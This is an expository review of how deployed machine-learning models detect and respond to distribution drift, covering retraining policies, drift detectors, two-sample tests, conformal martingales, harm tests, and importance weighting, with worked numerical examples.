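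*When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) presents CALIPER, a method for testing whether there is enough data to retrain after a drift alarm. It is designed for streams in which each state depends on the one before, such as readings from a car or a chemical plant. Using only the readings since the alarm, CALIPER predicts each new reading from what followed similar earlier ones, and varies how much weight the closest matches get. The learner retrains if there are enough close matches and the predictions get no worse as that weight increases. On four datasets, CALIPER did at least as well as the best fixed amount of data. It would not suit a stream of unrelated cases, such as loan applicants.

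Resets also discard knowledge that would help if an old relation came back. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, can preserve some of that knowledge. The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble, for example, trains a model on each new block of data and weights all its models by their performance on the latest block. A model trained last winter can regain influence when winter returns, provided the ensemble has kept it.

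Adaptive Random Forest (ARF) is an ensemble of Hoeffding trees, each with its own change detector. Hoeffding trees are decision trees that learn from one case at a time and add a split only when they have enough data to justify it. For each new case, every tree draws a random number with an average of six and trains on the case that many times, which makes the trees differ. When a tree's detector gives a warning, ARF starts growing a replacement in the background, and if the detector then raises an alarm, ARF swaps the replacement in. A false alarm therefore replaces only one tree, not the whole model. The trees vote on each prediction, with more accurate trees counting for more.

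ARF depends on labels arriving promptly. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) cites an experiment in which delaying labels by a fixed 1,000 cases markedly lowered ARF's performance.

### Scheduled and triggered retraining

The simplest alternative to a detector is to retrain at fixed intervals. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared this policy in 3,933 runs with retraining when the error over recent cases passed a threshold and retraining when ADWIN raised an alarm. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and each new model took effect only after a delay for training and deployment. The learner was a linear classifier. The table shows accuracy after the change on simulated streams of 10,000 cases, with the model frozen between retrainings.

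| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule clearly performed best for abrupt and gradual change. The error threshold performed best when two relations alternated every 1,000 cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. The fixed schedule also performed best on streams built from network traffic and loan records.

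The triggered policies failed in opposite ways. The threshold policy often used all its refits on false alarms before the change came. ADWIN rarely fired during gradual change, using only 30% of its refits. In a separate check on card-fraud data, where frauds are rare, it used all its refits on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

The threshold failed largely because it was set too low. The normal error rate was 23.8%, with a standard deviation of about three points from chance alone over a window of 200 cases. The 27% threshold was therefore only about one standard deviation above normal, whereas DDM's threshold of three standard deviations would have been about 33%. Dasari's results on slow deployment support this explanation. When each refit took 520 cases to deploy, the policy could waste fewer refits early on, and its accuracy after abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly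 above the schedule's average. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against tight thresholds than against triggered retraining in general.

Slow deployment can also disrupt a retraining schedule. When a refit was due every 500 cases but took 520 cases to deploy, every second refit was skipped because the previous one was still in progress.

When the model also updated itself after every label, its accuracy on the simulated streams was about 77% under all of these policies, including no retraining. However, Dasari assumed that labels arrive immediately, and a learner that updates continuously loses much of its advantage when they do not.

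The best policy also depends on what retraining costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, choose the schedule that minimises

$$\text{cost per refit} \times \text{number of refits} + \text{cost per error} \times \text{number of errors}$$

For the device, suppose a refit is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 60 errors. After the concept drift, a new rule prevents 0.12 errors per case, so a refit becomes worthwhile after 500 cases. After the covariate shift, it never does. Detectors don't factor in this trade-off, and Regol and colleagues found that they trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive. Regol and colleagues' own method forecasts how the current model and a new one would perform, using past models' scores on later data, much as in a drift matrix. It retrains if the forecast gain, allowing for uncertainty, justifies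 the expense. It beat the existing methods they tested on seven datasets.

Sadeghian and colleagues also found, in a comparison on 13 streams, that the best policy depended on the cost of retraining. When that cost was low, the policies that retrained most often did best. Their own policy retrains only if a detector has fired, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has measurably fallen. When retraining was more expensive, this policy beat alarm-triggered retraining, scheduled retraining and no retraining on four of the streams, but only within a limited range of costs on each. They had predicted that it would do at least as well as simpler policies everywhere, but it did not.

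The timing of retraining can matter even when the number of updates is the same. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that, with delayed labels, a learned policy outperformed a fixed schedule that updated equally often. The policy based each decision on drift and performance signals and the expected cost of an update.

### The Window Dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, February 2026) raises a more fundamental objection to detectors, arguing that the drift a detector finds is a product of the chosen window and not necessarily of the process that generates the data.

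In their example, a stream's mean rises in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. A detector that cuts this stretch in half compares two averages that differ by about 5, half the true difference between the start and the end. A later cut brings the newer average closer to the current mean, but it also moves the older average further from the starting mean because the older part then contains most of the rise. Even after an abrupt change, both averages are accurate only if the cut falls exactly at the change, and the time of the change is unknown. ADWIN tries many cuts, but it still compares averages over stretches of data.

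Their second argument is that operators can seldom check an alarm, because nobody has a record of when a real stream changed. A detector can raise accuracy without finding real drift, though researchers often treat higher accuracy as evidence that it has found some. Each alarm triggers a refit on newer data, which helps even without drift when neighbouring cases resemble each other. Detectors that fire more often therefore tend to do better, up to a point.

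Gower-Winter and colleagues then compared 22 methods on 11 streams of 1,600 to 581,012 cases, using test-then-train evaluation. They paired simple learners, which restarted from scratch after every alarm, with four detectors. Two of these, DDM and ADWIN, track errors, and the other two track inputs. They also tested three ordinary random forests without a detector. One was trained on the first 100 cases and never updated. The other two were refitted at fixed intervals of 50 to 5,000 cases, one on the latest batch alone and the other on all past data. The table shows selected results. Rialto contains pictures of ten buildings in Venice in changing light, and Luxembourg contains survey answers.

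| Method | Median rank | Rialto | Luxembourg | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | 2 | 72.8% | 94.8% | 88.3% |
| Aggregated Mondrian Forest (no detector) | 3 | 82.8% | 95.4% | 85.0% |
| Random forest refitted on all past data | 3 | 81.3% | 94.3% | 78.2% |
| Random forest refitted on the latest batch | 4 | 80.3% | 93.9% | 81.9% |
| Hoeffding tree, reset by DDM | 9 | 41.5% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
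| Hoeffding tree, reset by ADWIN | 12 | 44.5% | 85.0% | 83.9% |
| Hoeffding tree, reset on a schedule | 13 | 53.9% | 64.0% | 86.0% |
| Hoeffding tree, never reset | 13 | 27.3% | 90.2% | 80.2% |
| Frozen random forest | 14 | 14.2% | 91.0% | 62.6% |
| Repeating the last label | 22 | 0.0% | 48.0% | 84.8% |

The type of learner mattered more than the detector. The four adaptive forests had median ranks from 2 to 4, while the ten pairings of a detector with a simple learner ranged from 9 to 16. Only one of those four forests, ARF, uses detectors.

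How much refitting helps depends on the stream. It raised the forest's accuracy from 14.2% to about 80% on Rialto, but only from 91.0% to about 94% on Luxembourg. The frozen forest had only 100 training cases, so the gap between it and the forest that used all past data is partly due to a lack of data. But the latest-batch forest trained on just 50 cases each time, so its improvement on Rialto came from using recent data.

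Old data was still useful on eight of the eleven streams, where the forest that used all past data beat the one that used only the latest batch. The latest-batch forest won on electricity prices and on two streams of insect recordings designed to contain drift. On the electricity prices and a forest-cover stream, both forests did worse than repeating the last label.

Most stream learners in the comparison could update after every case, while the refitted forests had to wait for the next batch. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore reran ARF and the Aggregated Mondrian Forest on the same batch schedule as the refitted forests. ARF lost accuracy on all eleven streams. It fell from 72.8% to 63.3% on Rialto, and from 89.4% to 69.7% on forest cover, where updates came every 5,000 cases. The Mondrian forest lost about eight points on Rialto and fifteen on forest cover. In this rerun, at least one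 of the two refitted forests beat both stream learners on every stream. An operator would have had to know in advance which refitted forest to use, but the result shows how much stream learners' accuracy depends on immediate labels.

Detectors did better in the experiment when the learner was a single Hoeffding tree. All the detectors tested then had median ranks between 9 and 12, better than the 13 for scheduled resets. With naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, scheduled resets ranked 12 and beat three of the five detectors, including DDM and ADWIN. The evidence favours a strong learner with regular refits over a weak learner with a detector, but it does not show that alarms are uninformative.

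### The case for detectors

The refitted forests had a label for every case and could be refitted any number of times. On Rialto, that meant more than 1,600 refits, and the last refit of the forest that used all past data was on about 82,000 cases. Few operators could do the same if each label required a doctor's time or each new model needed approval.

When labels are expensive, a detector can reduce how many the operator needs. Estimating an error rate takes fewer labels than training a complex model, so the operator can label a small random sample for monitoring and a full training set only after an alarm. Labelling only a sample makes detection slower. If the operator labels one case in ten, the 190 labels that DDM needs after the device's covariate shift take 1,900 cases to collect.

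Detectors can also save computing. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, compared refitting after every batch with several triggered policies. Refitting every time was often the most accurate but used the most computing. Their own method divides the inputs into clusters, runs a separate ADWIN on the errors in each, and updates the model only when one of these detectors finds a change. It cut retraining effort by up to 75% with competitive accuracy. However, they created the changes by sorting ordinary datasets so that one cluster of inputs followed another, which is unusually favourable to a method that monitors clusters. They also report only single runs.

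Separate detectors also show where a model has got worse, which an overall error rate can hide. If errors double for one user in twenty, the overall error rises by only a twentieth. A detector on that user's errors would have a much larger change to find, but fewer cases to work with. The time of an alarm can also help the operator find a cause, such as a new sensor or a change in hospital procedure. A scheduled refit might restore the accuracy without anyone learning what had gone wrong. Gower-Winter and colleagues themselves say that detection is not pointless, and call for methods that describe where and how data change, not only when.

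The choice among common detectors may matter little. In June 2026 *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* compared eleven single detectors and four ensembles on six simulated streams and two real ones. With Hoeffding trees, the six detectors that compare windows each averaged an AUC of 0.68, and the best of the others reached about 0.69. Adaptive random forest (ARF) averaged 0.83.

The gap between ARF and the rest probably overstates the value of an ensemble. The experiments used a window of 50 cases, so a single learner that retrained after an alarm had little data, while ARF kept learning from every case. On simulated streams where a sine-shaped boundary changed abruptly, the tree's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.56 with most single detectors, which is close to guessing. Gama and colleagues had found that DDM worked well with a decision tree on similar streams, but their tree could train on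 every case since the warning. The results on the two real streams are less trustworthy, because the figures for two families of detector match almost column for column, which may be a copying error.

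## Detecting change from inputs without labels

A label can take weeks to arrive, but the operator has each input at the moment of prediction. The operator can therefore detect a change in the inputs before seeing any of the errors it causes. When the share of high readings on the warning device jumps from 20% to 60%, ten readings include six high ones on average. At the old rate, six or more would occur less than 1% of the time. DDM needed about 190 labelled cases to detect the same change from the device's errors. However, the operator cannot tell from inputs alone whether the model has got worse.

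### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test measures how unlikely the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. In drift detection, one set is a reference sample from a stable period and the other is a window of recent inputs. For a yes-or-no input like the device's reading, the test can compare shares. If p is the old share of high readings and q the share among n new ones, then

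$$z = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For a continuous input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

Testing each input separately misses changes in how inputs vary together. If two sensors used to rise and fall together and now move in opposite directions, each may still have its old distribution. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares joint distributions. It uses a kernel k, a function that is near 1 for similar inputs and near 0 for dissimilar ones:

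$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(\tilde x,\tilde x')] - 2E[k(x,\tilde x)]$$

Here x and x′ are random old inputs, and the letters with tildes are random new ones. For the device, let k be 1 if two readings match and 0 if they differ. After the covariate shift, two old readings match with probability 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.44. The squared MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. To judge whether the value is significant, the operator can pool the old and new samples, split them at random many times and see how often a random split gives a value at least as large. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MMD as effective for high-dimensional data, provided the kernel suits the data.

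D3, the discriminative drift detector, marks the inputs in a window as old or new, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC passes a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. Gower-Winter and colleagues ran D3 with both logistic regression and a Hoeffding tree because the choice of classifier affects which changes D3 can detect. For example, logistic regression on the raw inputs cannot detect that a sensor's readings have become more spread out around the same average.

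Operators can also run these tests on the model's outputs. One output score is easier to test than hundreds of inputs, and a change in an input that the model ignores will not set off an alarm. But the model computes its outputs from the inputs, so the outputs carry no information about the labels that the inputs lack.

For images, operators usually test a shorter list of features extracted by a neural network. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) applied this approach to a switch from one collection of aerial images to another. Detection rates generally rose with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of Kolmogorov–Smirnov, detected the change consistently even with the smallest window, while others needed many more images.

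### Significant changes that do little harm

If the share of high readings rises only from 20% to 21%, the z statistic is 0.8 with 1,000 new readings, 2.5 with 10,000 and 7.9 with 100,000. The device's error rises from 0.160 to 0.163 in every case. A large enough sample makes almost any change statistically significant, so a test's p-value is a poor measure of how much the change increases the error.

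Measures of the change's size, such as MMD or the classifier's AUC, don't have this defect, but they don't measure damage either. The table gives their exact values for the device, without sampling noise.

| Change | Share of high readings | Squared MMD | AUC, old against new | Error, warning on high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| Small covariate shift | 21% | 0.0002 | 0.505 | 0.163 |
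| Label shift | 15% | 0.005 | 0.525 | 0.130 |
| Covariate shift | 60% | 0.32 | 0.700 | 0.280 |
| Concept drift | 20% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.240 |

The label shift changes the input distribution more than the small covariate shift does, yet it lowers the error. The concept drift does not change the input distribution.

The z-test also assumes that readings are independent. If high readings come in runs of ten on average, the share among 10,000 readings varies nearly four times as much by chance, and the rise to 21% gives a z of about 0.65 instead of 2.5. An operator who ignored the runs would get frequent false alarms.

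### Repeated testing and betting

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the operator runs it once. If the operator runs it every day on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%. Retesting a growing sample raises the chance more slowly, but it still approaches 100%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated repeated testing with a bound that should have failed 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it at one fixed sample size, but the failure rate soon passed 10% when they checked it repeatedly as data arrived.

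A simple way to correct for repeated testing is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among all the planned tests. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because tests on overlapping data tend to raise false alarms together. Sequential tests don't need this correction because they accumulate evidence in a form that the operator can check at any time.

A conformal test martingale is a sequential test built on bets. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

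1. Give each case a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest reference cases.
2. Convert the newest score into a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Bet against that even spread. Starting with a wealth of 1, multiply it after each case by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where the stake ε can depend only on earlier p-values. A negative stake wins when p-values are small, which means that new cases are unusually strange.

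If the data are exchangeable, no betting strategy can expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever becoming rich:

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

An alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs.

For the device, a high reading scores 1 and a low reading scores 0. Against a large reference sample with 20% high readings, a high reading gets a p-value between 0 and 0.2, and a low one gets a p-value between 0.2 and 1. Once 60% of readings are high, a bettor with a stake of −1 gains about 15% per reading on average and reaches 100 after about 32 readings. For the rise to 21%, the best constant stake needs about 30,000 readings to reach 100. The martingale controls false alarms, but it too will eventually signal a change that hardly matters.

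The bettor must see only the p-values because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, any martingale that uses the full data sequence stays constant under exchangeability and so can never accumulate evidence. With only the p-values, however, the bettor misses changes that leave them evenly spread. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs such changes even for a score based on full knowledge of the old distribution. A simpler example is a device whose score records only whether its prediction was wrong. If the share of high readings rises to 40% and the probability of an event after a high reading rises to 0.75, the error rate stays at exactly 0.16. The martingale then cannot accumulate evidence of change, although both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed.

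Exchangeability is also a strong assumption, because readings that come in runs violate it even without drift. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that a monitored model's continued adaptation can make successive scores more dependent on one another. The betting guarantee then no longer holds.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

No refinement of these tests can detect a change confined to P(y|x). To see why, imagine two worlds in which 20% of the device's readings are high. In the first, an event follows a high reading with probability 0.6, and in the second with probability 0.2. Take any alarm rule that uses only the inputs, the model's outputs and perhaps some random numbers. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, and everything else the rule uses has the same relation to them, so

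$$P_1(\text{alarm}) = P_2(\text{alarm})$$

Suppose the distribution of inputs is the same in two cases, but the relationship between inputs and labels changes only in the second. A detection rule that uses only inputs raises an alarm equally often in both, so if its false alarm rate in the first case is at most 5%, it detects the drift in the second at most 5% of the time. The same limit applies to rules based on the model's confidence or the disagreement between several models, because both depend only on inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found exactly zero change in all its label-free measures under pure concept drift in two domains. This result follows from the argument, so it would hold in any domain.

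An input monitor can detect concept drift only if the inputs also change. This happens when the inputs include past outcomes, such as earlier complications in a patient's record, which are in effect delayed labels.

The same argument limits estimates of accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift fully determine the new P(y|x). Every label-free estimate of harm therefore rests on an assumption that cannot be fully checked using unlabelled data.

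### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines an input monitor with one that uses labels. The combination is meant to ignore covariate shift that a model can handle, and to distinguish covariate shift that it can't handle from concept drift.

1. The main martingale scores each case by the model's error, such as the distance between the prediction and the true value, so it needs a label for every case.
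2. A second martingale scores only the inputs, by their distance from earlier ones. It needs no labels.
3. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH freezes the reference set and trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new. From the classifier it estimates how much more common each kind of input has become.
4. The main martingale then gives reference cases more weight if inputs like theirs have become more common. Its p-values stay evenly spread if P(y|x) is unchanged and the weights are right.
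5. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the input martingale has not, the diagnosis is concept drift. If both have, it is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

After the device's covariate shift, high readings are three times as common as before and low readings half as common. Weighting the reference cases by these factors (3 and 0.5) raises their error rate from 0.16 to 0.28, which matches the error rate on the new cases, so the main martingale raises no alarm. This is correct insofar as no better rule exists, but the device now makes errors nearly twice as often. An operator who cannot accept an error rate of 0.28 needs a separate check on it.

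WATCH's diagnosis fails when covariate shift and concept drift happen together. If the share of high readings rises to 60% and the probability of an event after a high reading falls to 0.2, both martingales can raise alarms, and WATCH will report an extreme covariate shift even though the device needs a new rule.

In their main test of harmless shift, Prinster and colleagues used survey data on medical spending and changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The prediction intervals still contained the true value 90% of the time, as intended. An ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one did not and its intervals became narrower. They also tested small photographs, increasing the brightness and the share of altered pictures in stages. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest stage, and the weighted one only at the most severe.

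They also compared detection delays after concept drift with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks how often the true value falls outside the interval. The strict guarantee below limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The relaxed one requires an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms.

| Data | WATCH, strict | Loss tracking, strict | WATCH, relaxed | Loss tracking, relaxed |
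|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected change at least three times as fast under the strict guarantee, but this advantage mostly disappeared on two of the three datasets under the relaxed one. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so the weighting prevents unnecessary alarms but does not speed up detection. These delays apply only when each label arrives immediately.

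*What Changed?* independently tested a reimplementation of WATCH and reported less favourable results. WATCH detected sharp changes very quickly, with delays of 34 to 51 cases on one type of stream. But it missed three of five changes on a subtler concept drift, and it raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold tried. The paper was promoting a rival method and ran its own code on few streams, so the result shows mainly that the estimated weights can be unstable.

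### Separating the two kinds of change

The rival method compares a reference window with a recent one using two classifiers. Both try to tell which window a case came from. The first sees only x, and the second sees x and y. If only the inputs have changed, the label adds nothing once x is known, and the second classifier can do no better than the first. Let Z be the window a case came from. The total information about Z then splits exactly into two parts:

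$$I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y\mid X)$$

The first part measures the change in inputs, and the second measures the change in P(y|x). The method estimates the second part as the first classifier's average log loss minus the second classifier's, on cases that neither was trained on. The total cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. For the device, the two parts are 0.086 and 0 after the covariate shift, 0 and 0.017 after the concept drift, and 0.086 and 0.027 after both. Unlike WATCH's diagnosis, this split detects the change in P(y|x) even when the inputs have changed too.

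If the first classifier is too weak to detect a difference in the inputs, the second may detect it through the label, and a covariate shift will look like concept drift. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proves that the estimate can overshoot by at most the first classifier's excess loss. An operator worried about false alarms should therefore focus on improving that classifier.

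Little overlap between the windows is a harder problem. When x alone almost always identifies the window, hardly any cases remain on which to compare the labels, so the second part is small whether or not P(y|x) changed. The monitor then reports that the windows are incomparable, which means the operator needs more data.

*What Changed?* tested the monitor on simulated streams of 20,000 cases with at most one change, halfway through. In 40 runs it raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the kind of change correctly. No false alarms in 40 runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%. Detection took 500 to 1,650 cases. A D3-type classifier detected the covariate shift after 1,000 cases but missed every concept drift.

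The second classifier needs labels, so late labels delay the detection of concept drift. In the paper, detection took 1,300 cases after the change with prompt labels, 2,300 with labels 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 with labels 2,000 cases late. Late labels did not affect the detection of covariate shift.

Diagnosing the type of change also reduced the number of labels needed. On one stream with concept drift, retraining after every alarm raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862, and retraining only after a diagnosis of concept drift did equally well. On the stream with covariate shift, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896, while retraining only after a diagnosis of concept drift used none. These streams were easy cases because each contained a single change of one kind. In real recordings of insects, every documented change combined covariate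 shift and concept drift.

### Testing for harm with labels

An operator who has labels can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if it raises the model's expected loss by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Their method computes an upper bound U on the loss before deployment and a lower bound L on the loss since, and raises an alarm when

$$L > U + \text{tolerance}$$

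The lower bound holds simultaneously at all times. Even with constant checking, the chance of ever raising an alarm for a harmless shift therefore stays below the chosen level, whatever form the shift takes.

The bounds make the test conservative. In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment put U about 0.025 above the measured error. With that margin and a tolerance of 0.05, the device's alarm level would be 0.235. The error after the covariate shift exceeds this level by 0.045, but the error after the concept drift exceeds it by only 0.005, so the concept drift would take roughly 80 times as many labels to detect. If the stream keeps drifting, the method has to track the average loss since deployment, so, like DDM, it is slow to detect a change after a long period of low loss.

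Their experiments show that the visible size of a change is a poor predictor of harm. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, drawn zigzags over or moved within the frame. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error beyond the tolerance of 10 points, although it looks like the least serious change to a person.

When labels are scarce, a second model can predict the missing ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, first compute the deployed model's average loss on many unlabelled cases, treating the predicted labels as true. They then correct this estimate by the average difference between the loss under true labels and the loss under predicted labels on a few labelled cases.

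Suppose the operator labels 100 of the device's readings, has thousands more without labels, and has a second model that predicts events correctly 95% of the time. With the labels alone, the standard error of the device's estimated error rate is 0.037. Adding the second model's predictions reduces it to about 0.022, which would otherwise take about 270 labelled readings. The device's own predictions would not help, because its error rate measured against them is always zero.

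The guarantee on false alarms holds however bad the guesses are, because the labelled cases correct them. But those cases must be a random sample of the stream, so a lender that sees outcomes only for the loans it granted cannot use the method for all applicants.

*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) reduces the number of labels needed by requesting them only after a label-free test raises an alarm. Checking the labels filters out false alarms, but by the two-worlds argument, a change confined to P(y|x) would seldom trigger a request. Continuously labelling a small random sample makes it possible to detect such changes.

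### Estimating harm without labels

With no labels at all, the answer depends on the assumption. Suppose an operator sees the share of high readings rise to 60% and knows nothing else. If P(y|x) is unchanged, the error is 0.28 and the rule is still the best one. If P(x|y) is unchanged, the device still reads high before 60% of events and on 10% of other occasions, so the new share π of events satisfies

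$$0.6\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.6$$

which gives π = 1. Every case is now an event, the error is 0.40, and the device should always warn. The same readings thus support two estimates of the error and two different rules. Only knowledge of the process, or some labels, can decide between them.

Other methods assume that a model will be less confident on inputs it gets wrong. They measure how easily a model can learn to disagree with its original predictions on new inputs while staying accurate on old ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this disagreement to flag harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift.

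*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) adapts the idea to TabPFN and TabICL, networks pretrained to make predictions from any table of examples. Its monitor, CALD, briefly retrains a network's final part to predict differently from before on a new batch while still fitting a set of labelled old cases. These goals conflict when the batch resembles the old cases, which worsens the fit on those cases. They conflict less when the batch differs, so CALD raises an alarm when the fit is unusually good. Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 alternatives on harmful shifts and raised alarms much less often on harmless ones.

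The tests on those datasets covered changes in the inputs. CALD uses no labels from the new batch, so by the two-worlds argument it cannot detect a change confined to P(y|x). The proof that its signal exists covers only extreme shifts, and the proof's main condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it.

### The case for routine monitoring in hospitals

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates, and should test separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance. If the data have changed significantly, hospitals would test whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount, then look for the patients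 most affected.

Testing for change separately from testing performance is sound, because a harmless change then doesn't count as a failure. Testing performance only after detecting a change is riskier. Dolin and colleagues include labels in their test for concept drift, but a hospital with few labels might run only the input tests, and a change in P(y|x) alone would then never trigger a performance check.

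Dolin and colleagues prefer two-sample tests to conformal martingales, partly because patients' data are correlated over time and within hospitals, which violates exchangeability. But the same correlations also violate their own tests' assumption that cases within each window are independent. Two-sample tests also need a correction for repeated use, which martingales have built in. Dolin and colleagues argue more convincingly that a hospital should fix the tolerance, test and response before deployment, so that an alarm leads to a decision.

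## Reweighting old data to match new inputs

An input monitor can show that new cases differ from old ones weeks before the new labels arrive. If only the inputs have changed, the old labels are still right, but the old data contain the wrong mix of cases. Importance weighting corrects the mix by giving more weight to old cases whose inputs have become more common and less to the others, then refitting the model to the weighted data. This requires only labelled old cases and unlabelled new inputs.

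### The importance-weighting identity

Let p(x) be the old density of inputs, q(x) the new one, and ℓ a model's loss on a single case. The expected loss on new data is

$$E_{new}[\ell] = \int q(x)\,E[\ell\mid x]\,dx = \int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,E[\ell\mid x]\,dx = E_{old}[w(x)\,\ell]$$

where w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight. The derivation treats the expected loss at a given input, E[ℓ|x], as the same in both periods, which is true if P(y|x) has not changed. It also divides by p(x), so every input that can occur now must have been possible before. This is the overlap condition.

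The warning device needed no new rule when high readings became more common, because it could already give the right answer for each reading. Suppose a cheaper version has to give the same answer for every reading. In the training data events follow 20% of readings, so its best answer is "no event". Then the share of high readings rises from 20% to 90%. Low readings get a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and high readings a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The weighted event rate is

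$$0.8\times0.125\times0.1 + 0.2\times4.5\times0.6 = 0.55$$

and the best single answer switches to "event". On the new readings this lowers the error from 0.55 to 0.45. The original device, which can answer differently for low and high readings, has an error of 0.37 without any weighting.

### Estimating the ratio

In practice the operator has samples of old and new inputs, not their densities. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls it risky to estimate both densities and divide, because a small error in the denominator can cause a huge error in the ratio. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

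One way is to train a logistic classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as some drift detectors do, and convert its probabilities into weights:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_{old}}{n_{new}}\cdot\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{old}\mid x)}$$

With equal numbers of old and new readings, about 82% of the high ones are new. The odds that a high reading is new are therefore 4.5 to 1, and 4.5 is the correct weight for each old high reading.

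Kernel mean matching skips the classifier and chooses a weight for each old case so that the weighted old inputs resemble the new ones. If Φ(x) is the list of features that a kernel implicitly computes from x, the method minimises

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n_{old}}\sum_i w_i\,\Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_{new}}\sum_j \Phi(\tilde x_j)\Big\|^2$$

while keeping each weight between zero and a cap, and their average near one. This quantity is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the weighted old sample and the new one.

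Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) fits a function ŵ(x), usually a sum of bell-shaped curves centred on some of the new inputs. It aims to minimise the squared difference between ŵ and the true ratio w, averaged over old inputs. The true ratio is unknown, but by the importance-weighting identity E_old[ŵw] equals E_new[ŵ], so

$$E_{old}\big[(\hat w - w)^2\big] = E_{old}[\hat w^2] - 2\,E_{new}[\hat w] + \text{constant}$$

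The operator can estimate both remaining terms from samples. With a penalty on large coefficients, uLSIF solves only one system of linear equations, so it is fast. For the device, the minimum is at exactly 0.125 for low readings and 4.5 for high ones.

### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the fit depend on fewer cases. If the loss varies about equally at every input, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over

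$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

cases. For the device, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.125² + 0.2 × 4.5² = 4.06, so 1,000 old cases are worth about 246. With only 50 old cases, the effective sample size is about 12, and the weighted fit would still choose "no event" about a third of the time.

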